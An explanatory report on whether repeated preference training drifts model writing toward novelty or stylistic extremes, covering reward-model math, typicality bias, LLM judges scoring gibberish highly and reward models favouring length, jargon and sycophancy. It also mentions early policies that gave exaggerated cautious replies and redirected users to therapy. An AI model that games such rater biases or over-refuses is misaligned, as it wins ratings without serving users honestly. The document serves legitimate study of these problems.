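# Output drift toward novelty and stylistic extremes under repeated preference training

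## What is repeated preference training, and what would count as drift?

Preference training fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. The model produces two answers to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. It can also strengthen habits that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, a growing number of goblins and gremlins in its chat models' metaphors, to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. That reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problems without them, and the habit spread to conversations where the user had not chosen the personality.

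The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), almost all current training pipelines include some kind of preference stage. Many developers repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the newest model each time. Whether this repetition pushes a model's writing toward novelty or exaggeration, rather than toward accuracy, depends first on what a single cycle does.

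### One round of training

Raters are the people or models who choose between answers, and a language model used as a rater is called a judge. The policy is the model being trained. Each round begins with the policy producing two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x, and a rater picking one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that comparisons are used because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A rater may mark how strongly one answer wins, on a scale of five or eight points, but training commonly uses only which answer won. The winning answer can still be wrong, because sometimes both are.

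Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, a lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons, so that the model assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

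The formula has no term for truth. If raters pick the answer with bullet points 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise alike, the best-fitting reward model gives bullet points a bonus of about 0.4, whatever the raters' reasons. A reward model can also go wrong about facts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes a pair of answers about American presidential elections. In one, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it claims to have searched the web and gets the number of electors wrong, yet the reward models scored this answer far higher. People wrote the pair by hand, while the reward models had learned only from machine-written answers, so the example doesn't show how often such errors happen.

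The last step of the round trains the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from a fixed model, the reference model, which is usually a copy of the policy as it stood before this step:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely produce. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Bai and colleagues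 used a β of only 0.001 and thought that the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points of reward, which is about the difference in reward between two answers when raters split 52 to 48.

For a given reward, the policy that maximises this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

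The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a phrase appears in one answer out of a thousand, and answers containing it score 0.3 points higher than the alternatives. With β at 0.1, the phrase's odds rise about 20-fold, and it ends up in about one answer out of fifty. With β at 0.05, it ends up in nearly three out of ten. Training in practice may stop well short of the optimum, but the formula shows how it can amplify even a rare habit.

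Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target by a shorter route. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute, so the exact form is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same Z(x) term, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy, the reference model and the comparisons, with the chosen answer written y_w and the rejected one y_l:

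$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

A developer can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run, but the policy still learns from whatever made raters pick one answer over another.

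### What changes when the cycle repeats

Repeated preference training differs from training for longer on the same comparisons because, in each new round, the latest policy writes new answers for raters to compare. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents this loop as an algorithm and lists the decisions a developer must make in each round.

The developer can train the next reward model on only the newest batch of comparisons, on all batches together, or on a sample from each that keeps the total size constant. The developer can then use the newest reward model alone or average it with earlier ones.

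The decision that matters most for drift is which model each round starts from. With a reset, every round starts from the original model, usually one that has had some supervised fine-tuning on example answers, while with continued training it starts from the policy the last round produced. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the starting point moves only part of the way toward the last policy.

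A reset discards the old weights, but the old policies' answers remain in the comparison data. The next reward model learns from them, so a habit can return that way. Continued training also carries the habit in the weights, and it tends to move the reference model. In the DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues, each cycle used its starting checkpoint as the reference model, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved in each cycle but not how far it moved overall. Some developers take a middle course and use a reference model that blends the original model with later checkpoints.

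The argument for repeating preference training is that a reward model's scores are least reliable at the top of the scale, because the first policy produced few answers good enough to score there. Training then pushes the policy into that region, which leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving. To collect more data there, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this roughly every week. They called the procedure "online", although they trained new models each time instead of continuously updating one.

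They checked the effect with a controlled experiment. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons, nearly all on early models. Another learned from a mixture of the same total size, with a third from the repeated rounds and a third from an intermediate stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is decent evidence that fresh comparisons help, though help was again measured by crowdworker preference. The paper also has evidence of a possible drawback. The final reward model picked the crowdworkers' choice in 74% of comparisons on early models, 70% at the intermediate stage and 67% in the repeated rounds. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so crowdworkers' choices may depend more on taste.

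Meta has recently worked on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. In each cycle, Meta collects conversations with the current model, annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they are, and Meta fits Bradley-Terry reward models to the rankings. It then trains the new version with supervised fine-tuning, a small amount of DPO and then reinforcement learning, and compares it with the deployed model in a week-long test on real users.

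The paper shows how quickly preference data becomes outdated. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch but only 57.2% from the October batch, where chance is 50%. Retraining with the October data raised agreement on the October batch to 72.1%. In a test from a common starting checkpoint, prompts from conversations with the latest model also gave 10.6% more depth of engagement than prompts from conversations with older versions. The team aimed to increase engagement throughout and monitored accuracy to avoid losing too much of it.

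### Drift, improvement and noise

Drift is a change in a model's outputs that nobody asked for and that continues in one direction over rounds of preference training.

Plenty of steady change is intended. Between the second and eighth versions of Meta's model, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Annotators had been flagging and rewriting those replies, so this change was intended. At an early stage of the Anthropic project, by contrast, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question and sent users to therapy at the first sign of displeasure. Raters had been working on harmlessness, but no one had wanted those behaviors. The distinction is less clear when the instructions are vague. Bai and colleagues largely let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, so almost any popular change could be defended as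 helpful. A workable rule is to count a change as intended only if the developer's stated aim or the raters' guidelines name it.

To count as drift, a change must also continue in one direction. Emoji use in Meta's model jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team then changed its annotation guidelines and data to bring it down. The rise might have become drift if the team had left it alone, but a spike followed by a correction doesn't count.

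Some differences are also due to chance. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed will produce models that write somewhat differently, and a judge's scores vary too. Roe and colleagues planted a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism in a model, trained it over several cycles, and had GPT-4o-mini score the trait from 1 to 100. To account for chance variation, they counted a run as amplification only if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than just after the trait was planted, a margin chosen to exceed the noise between runs. This threshold is sensible, but a single high cycle is enough to pass it. A change in the same direction in most rounds and in several independent runs would be stronger evidence. Wolf and colleagues, for instance, repeated most of their settings with eight seeds.

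### Three meanings of "novelty"

People use the word for at least three properties of text, and a model can gain one while losing another.

The simplest sense of novelty is improbability, or how unlikely a single answer is under some fixed language model. Its opposite is typicality. This report uses "novelty" in this sense unless it says otherwise. Variety is how much a model's answers differ from one another when it answers many times. A model can have novelty without variety if it always gives the same bizarre answer, or variety with little novelty if it shuffles among a hundred stock phrases.

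The remaining sense of drift is distance from human writing as a whole. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define it as the KL divergence between the distribution of human language and that of the model's output, though they concede that nobody can compute it in practice. The penalty in preference training instead measures distance from a reference model, which may itself write unlike a person. They also study a different kind of training, in which a program checks the final answer and no rater takes part. Still, one of their examples illustrates this sense of drift well. In the style that users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models, "Only owners can merge" becomes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." The words are ordinary but oddly combined, and the style recurs often enough that people have built translators for it.

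In a more extreme example, Roe and colleagues gave a small model a superstitiously optimistic manner and retrained it repeatedly on its own answers to people's dilemmas about work, health and practical decisions. This run used plain imitation of the answers, without preference pairs. By the last cycles, the judge's score for the trait was near its maximum, and the answers had become mostly rows of emojis associated with luck. No human adviser writes like that, though the answers were much alike. The usual measure of improbability averages how surprising each word is given the words before it. After the first few emojis, each further one is easy to predict, so the average can be low even for a text that is absurd as a whole.

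Answers can also become more varied while their style becomes more uniform. This happened early in most of the DPO runs where the lucky trait grew, as the model spread its probability over more possible continuations.

A stylistic extreme is a surface feature, such as length, emojis or a favourite metaphor, that the model uses far more than the starting model did or than people do. It need not involve anything improbable. For example, numbered lists are among the most familiar forms of writing, but a model that answers every question with one has still gone to an extreme.

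### The hypothesis and its rivals

The suspicion that repeated preference training favours novelty over accuracy contains two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The first claim is about the writing. If it holds, the policy's answers to the same prompts should become less probable under a fixed language model with each round, or some stylistic feature should keep rising well past its level in the starting model and in human text. The second claim is about correctness. If it holds, accuracy on fixed questions should fall, or should improve less than the ratings do. A smaller improvement is hard to test for because win rates and test scores have no common unit. It would be hard to explain away ratings that kept rising for several rounds after accuracy had levelled off.

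At least three other outcomes are possible. One is that there is no drift. Fresh comparisons in each round could correct the excesses of the previous one, and a reset could remove most of any that had accumulated, so stylistic features would rise and fall without a trend.

Drift may also run toward familiar text. If raters like what reads easily, the formula that can multiply the probability of a rare phrase will do the same for a common one. Bai and colleagues report that RLHF narrows a model's range of outputs, but the narrower range could consist of either common or uncommon wording. Drift toward familiar text is also compatible with half of the first claim, since a model could write increasingly predictable sentences while using more and more bullet points.

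Finally, style and accuracy may rise together. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains a step that the short one left out. After preference training, the larger models in Bai and colleagues' study did better on most standard tests, and also on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The TruthfulQA gains came from training on a fixed set of comparisons, so they don't show the effect of repeating the training. To separate this outcome from the hypothesis, an experiment has to track correctness and style over the same rounds, and check whether raters still favour the showier answer when both are equally correct.

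## Do raters prefer novel writing or familiar writing?

Most of the direct evidence counts against the idea that raters prefer novel writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that people who rated chatbot answers favoured familiar, predictable text, even among equally correct answers. They call this typicality bias, and they had expected it from findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and that text that is easy to read seems truer and better to them.

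### How strong is typicality bias?

A typical answer may win simply because it is more accurate, so a fair test has to compare answers of equal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness rating. To measure typicality, they took each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under a base model, which is a language model before any fine-tuning. They then assumed that the reward behind a rater's choice has this form:

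$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here r_true is how well the answer serves its purpose, α is the weight on typicality, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. If raters had no preference for familiar text, α would be zero. The fitted α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

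At these values, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival wins about 59% of the time instead of 50%. One standard deviation in this data is about 0.6 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural-log probability). The paper reports a gain of 17 to 19 percentage points, but for a move twice as large, from one standard deviation less typical than the rival to one standard deviation more typical. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

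*Verbalized Sampling* also includes a broader but weaker test. Five smaller base models assigned probabilities to the answers in pairs from four preference datasets, including one rated by GPT-4. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This suggests that the bias isn't limited to HelpSteer or to human raters, but the test didn't control for correctness.

The main estimate is also imperfect because two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, completeness or length. A garbled answer, for example, is both improbable and unhelpful, and raters are right to mark it down. Some of the 0.57 therefore probably reflects a preference for good writing, and the preference for familiarity itself may be smaller.

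### What the bias does to a policy in one round

The exact form of the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), turns this taste into a prediction. Putting the biased reward into it gives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; e^{\epsilon(x)/\beta}$$

The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when Z(x) rescales the probabilities. The exponential of (α/β) log π_ref is π_ref raised to the power α/β, which combines with the π_ref already in front:

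$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Any positive α makes the power greater than one, and this increases the lead of answers that were already common. Take three equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let α be twice β, so that the power is 3. The cubes are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which add up to 0.244. Dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities:

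$$0.6,\; 0.3,\; 0.1 \;\longrightarrow\; 0.885,\; 0.111,\; 0.004$$

The rarest joke falls from one answer in ten to about one in 250. With an unbiased reward, all three jokes would have kept their old probabilities, because they are equally good. The policy's answers become less varied and also less novel, since its typical answer is now a more probable one.

A better answer can still overcome the bias. For a rare answer B to become more common than a familiar answer A, its true quality must exceed A's by more than (α + β) log(p_A/p_B), where p_A and p_B are the reference probabilities. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the rarest joke would need to be 0.54 points better than the most common one, an advantage that would win 63% of comparisons on quality alone. Without the bias, 0.18 points would be enough. Typicality therefore matters most where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes,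 stories and the wording of almost any text, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a tie-breaker.

The fitted α of 0.57 can't go straight into this formula because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the equivalent α is only about 0.003. With β at 0.1, the power is 1.03, which sharpens the distribution slightly. With the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used in their early assistant, it would be about 3.9 if training reached the optimum. The bias in the ratings is well supported, but its effect on a policy depends heavily on the penalty β and, over several rounds, also on whether the reference model changes.

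Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove raters' bias toward conventional text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of their preferences would preserve this bias.

However, the trained model can still produce much of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with a probability, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. For example, a model that gives the same coffee joke five times in a row can still produce others if the prompt asks for several at once.

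### Ordinary readers and short stories

Helpfulness ratings may be a poor guide to fiction, where readers might welcome surprise. The evidence on ordinary readers is thin, but it doesn't show much appetite for difficult writing. Politis' *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής* ("The luxury of the human signature"), a column in a Cypriot newspaper, describes an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. Each of 1,682 Americans read one of six stories, all about 1,000 words long. Three were published stories by people, and GPT-4 wrote the other three using the themes and some narrative elements of those.

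Readers rated the GPT-4 stories higher in quality and more absorbing. They also gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human-written, whether or not the label was true. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* ("People prefer AI stories"), a German radio report on what is probably the same research, mentions one explanation from the researchers, that AI text is usually clearer and less complex than human literature. That would fit typicality bias, although preferring clear prose is not quite the same as preferring probable prose. The study also used only three pairs of stories, so the result may partly depend on which stories were chosen.

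### Judges that reward nonsense

The most striking evidence that raters reward novelty comes from language models acting as raters. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models to rate short texts out of ten for literary quality. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 report by the news agency AFP in The Star, he began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon.

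The last versions were close to gibberish. GPT gave a high rating to one that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Heilig found that models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 also rated this kind of writing highly, even when they used their reasoning features. When he added nonsense to arguments, it sometimes raised their ratings and sometimes lowered them.

Heilig's work had not yet been peer reviewed, and AFP's report gives neither the scores nor the number of trials, so the size of the effect is unclear. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them, which would complicate repeated tests. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who took no part in the work, doubted that people are so different from the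 models. The report mentions no human ratings of the same texts that could test this.

GPT also may not have been rewarding novelty itself. The sentences are improbable sequences of words, but their imagery is familiar. Blood, neon and existential dread are common in writing that tries to be literary, so a judge could learn to associate them with quality even when the sentence is meaningless. If so, a policy trained on its ratings would move toward one overwrought style, with more novelty than plain prose but very little variety. Heilig is concerned that developers increasingly use models to judge other models, which could pass this kind of preference from one version to the next.

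### What professional writers make of improbable phrases

Close readers are harder to impress with unusual wording. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers to examine short passages of fiction phrase by phrase. In the main study, fifty passages came from *New Yorker* stories and fifty from OLMo and OLMo-2, two language models with public training data. The writers marked whether each selected phrase made sense on its own, fitted its context, and was novel. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The study collected 8,618 of these annotations, including those from a small follow-up on newer models.

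Saakyan and colleagues compared the annotations with a measure of how rare each phrase is in the models' training text, which contains trillions of tokens. For each word, a program finds the longest run of words immediately before it that also occurs in the training text, then counts how often the word follows that run there. Phrases made of unfamiliar word combinations score high. This measure is close to defining novelty as improbability under a language model, but it uses counts from the training text instead of a model's predictions.

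Rarer phrases were more likely to count as creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of the rarity score. About 91% of the annotations on the rarest quarter of phrases did not call the phrase creative, but the writers called only 7% of all the phrases they saw novel. Stronger evidence against equating rarity with creativity is that a quarter of the creative phrases were less rare than average. One of them was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer admired for what it conveyed about the narrator's relationship.

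The result most relevant to preference training is that rarer phrases suited their context as well as common ones in the human passages, but less well in the models' passages. Each additional standard deviation of rarity lowered the odds of a phrase fitting its context by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2, the newer and larger model. A writer also marked a phrase from a newer system, GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", as out of place. In the follow-up, which used five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that a phrase was creative were about half those for human writing.

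Raters like these would therefore not reward a policy simply for choosing rarer words, and a model's rarer choices are often worse. Saakyan and colleagues found that model judges were less reliable. The judges recognised novel phrases fairly well, and their novelty ratings matched expert preferences on a separate dataset better than the rarity score did, but they had particular trouble identifying phrases that didn't fit. A judge with that weakness could credit Heilig's gibberish for originality without noticing that it makes no sense.

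### Does training change a judge's taste?

Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, might strengthen a judge model's preference for familiar writing as the model's own writing becomes more familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, with public checkpoints of the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the model after DPO. Each checkpoint wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

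The writing did become more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured this by the average surprise per token, the negative log-probability, under the other family's base model. After supervised fine-tuning, surprise was 9% below the base model's level for OLMo-2's stories and 25% below it for Zephyr's. Almost all of the change came at this stage, before any preference training. After DPO, surprise rose slightly, to 7% and 24% below the base models' levels. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always make writing more predictable; *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and dataset. But the results for these two families don't support the idea that preference training makes writing more typical.

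This measure misses one effect of DPO, which seems to have moved the stories toward a house style that was no more predictable to an outside model. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured each story's surprise under the family's fully trained model and subtracted its surprise under the family's base model. A negative result means that training has made this kind of story more familiar within the family. For OLMo-2, the average fell from −0.12 nats per token after supervised fine-tuning to −0.57 after DPO, and for Zephyr it fell from −0.14 to −0.33. The OLMo-2 result is cleaner because neither scoring model had written the stories. For Zephyr, the DPO model was also the fully trained model, so it scored its own stories.

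The judges changed much less. To measure their preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge 200 pairs of stories and recorded its probability of choosing each story, averaged over both display orders. They estimated how that probability varied with the difference in surprise, holding length constant. When asked which story was better, no trained judge had an estimated preference for the more predictable story that was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The data are compatible with an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on pairs with an unusually large difference in surprise.

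OLMo-2's base model already favored the more predictable story by about 2.3 points in an average pair, where the two stories differed in predictability by 0.4 nats per token. At the same gap, the HelpSteer estimate implies a preference of almost 6 points. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the judge's preference looks weaker than the HelpSteer raters'.

Asking for the "more creative" story gave a different result. As a basic check, Nik Khah and Bahreini had each judge choose between a story and the same words in random order. Both base models passed under either question, and the trained judges passed when the question was which text was better. When it was which text was more creative, all of them failed:

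| Judge | Picked the intact story as "better" | Picked the intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 98% | 47% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 98% | 40% |

The OLMo-2 judges mostly chose whichever text came first, which gives a result near 50% when the order changes, so most of these failures don't show a preference for nonsense. The exception is the Zephyr judge after supervised fine-tuning, which confidently chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it takes "creative" to mean "unusual" and doesn't require the text to make even minimal sense. Heilig reported similar behaviour in much larger models, and this result makes his finding a little more credible.

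The results on real stories are less clear. Zephyr's DPO judge favored the less predictable story when the question was about creativity, while the OLMo-2 judges slightly favored the more predictable one. Each pair contained stories from two different training stages, so an apparent preference for unpredictable writing might reflect some other difference between the stages.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to solve this by making pairs that differed only in predictability, but failed. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, made the stories less predictable but also introduced contradictions. Choosing the less predictable of several ordinary stories had a similar problem. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. Eight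 pairs are weak evidence, but these results add to the doubt about HelpSteer, because raters who choose the familiar text may often be choosing it for its coherence.

### Rewarding novelty on purpose

In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) trained models on preferences for creative answers. They assembled more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as finding new uses for an object. At least two people had rated the creativity of each response. They made 42,058 preference pairs from the English responses, choosing the response with the higher creativity score in each pair.

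They also changed the DPO loss, so that some pairs count for more than others:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lambda_d\, d_w + \lambda_n\, n_w + \lambda_s\, s_w + \lambda_q\, q_w\big)\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}\Big]$$

The last factor, ℓ_DPO, is the log σ term from the ordinary DPO loss. The bracket before it contains four scores for the chosen response: diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. Each λ weights one score. Diversity is the response's average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the prompt. Surprise is how improbable the response is under another language model, Gemma-2-27B, so it corresponds to what this report calls novelty. The score called "novelty" measures how far apart in meaning the response's words are, then takes the absolute difference from the same figure for the other preferred responses. A response whose words are unusually close in meaning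 can therefore also score as novel.

The multiplier can't turn a losing response into a winner, because people have already chosen the more creative of the two and the scores only affect how strongly the policy learns from that choice. A bizarre response that raters disliked isn't rewarded for being surprising. This is safer than asking a judge to reward unusual text directly, provided the original ratings are sound.

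Ismayilzada and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in this way. Based on automatic measures and human evaluations, they report that the models gave more novel, diverse and surprising responses than versions trained with supervised fine-tuning alone or ordinary DPO, and than GPT-4o, while quality stayed high. The quality score in the loss came from a reward model trained on preferences, so it may share some of the usual biases. The result shows that one round of preference training can increase novelty when developers select for it. The tests involved poems, metaphors, design ideas and similar tasks, most of which have no single correct answer, so the effect on factual accuracy is unclear.

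### Do these findings conflict?

These results seem to conflict largely because the raters were asked different questions. The HelpSteer raters judged helpfulness and leaned toward familiar text, while Heilig's judges rated literary quality and gave nonsense high marks. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* kept the models and texts in its scrambling test the same and changed one word of the question. With that change, a trained judge went from choosing the story 88% of the time to choosing the scrambled words 87% of the time. Asking a judge for "creative" or "literary" answers may therefore make outputs drift in a different direction than asking for better answers.

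The answer also depends on who the raters are. Professional writers working slowly and carefully noticed when a striking phrase didn't fit, but model judges often missed it. Crowdworkers who compare whole answers under time pressure probably fall between the two, though none of these studies gave all three groups the same texts.

A particular strange habit can spread even if raters prefer familiar answers overall, because typicality bias depends on the average over all the tokens in an answer and so hardly penalises one odd word. If a 200-token answer replaces an ordinary word with one that is a thousand times less probable, and the rest is equally predictable, its average log-probability falls by about 0.035 nats per token. At an α of 0.57, this reduces its reward by 0.02 points and its chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%. If a reward model gave goblin metaphors a bonus of 0.1 points, the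 bonus would be five times as large as that penalty.

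## Which stylistic features win ratings without adding accuracy?

Typicality bias concerns how probable an answer's wording is as a whole, but raters also respond to particular features, such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. The effect of any one feature on ratings is hard to measure because features often appear together. An answer with a list may win because of the list, or because a more capable model wrote it. To isolate a feature's effect, researchers change only that feature and ask raters to compare the two versions.

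In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a format such as bold type and removed it, making 200 pairs for each format. A rater who didn't care about bold type would choose each version half the time.

A language model has to rewrite an answer to remove jargon or flattery, and it may also fix a clumsy sentence or change the tone. To control for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used two rewrites, one to add the feature to the original answer and another to remove it from the result. Raters compare only the two rewrites, so both versions should carry most of the side effects of rewriting.

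The method does not perfectly isolate length. In the paper's example of added length, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging for 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol levels, so the long version has more facts and jargon as well as more words.

### Where people and models disagree

In 2024, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 preferred several of the same stylistic features. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In about 170,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 also tended to choose answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, although GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis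 and links.

Those figures compare different answers, so content could explain part of the gap. The stripped pairs are better evidence. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 90% of them, the version with links or emojis in 87%, and the version with a list in 76%, with ties counted as half a win. This test used only models as judges.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested both people and models on length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's framing) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones), with 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged them.

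The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half expected by chance, but they did worse than chance on jargon and vagueness. They chose the longer version 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. They chose the version with jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. Both the reward models and people chose lists in almost 90% of pairs. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it in about 50% of pairs, but the three judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85%.

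People disliked padding in the rewritten pairs, which seems to contradict the Chatbot Arena votes. The likely explanation is that longer answers usually contain more information, but in these pairs they mostly didn't.

The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these features. After the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, agreement among the three raters was 72% on length and 74% on sycophancy, while random choices would average 75%. Agreement was higher for jargon, lists and vagueness, but the researchers rated vagueness themselves because the questions required knowledge of their field. The finding that reward models overvalue jargon is therefore the most reliable of the five.

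### How the bias gets into a reward model

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

A preference of this size can turn into a near-certain choice. A reward model that learned the 65.5% preference exactly would give lists a bonus of 0.64 points, so if two answers differed only in the list, it would score the one with the list higher every time. The reward models could therefore reach 90% without exaggerating the preference in the data, because that figure counts which answer scores higher and ignores the margin.

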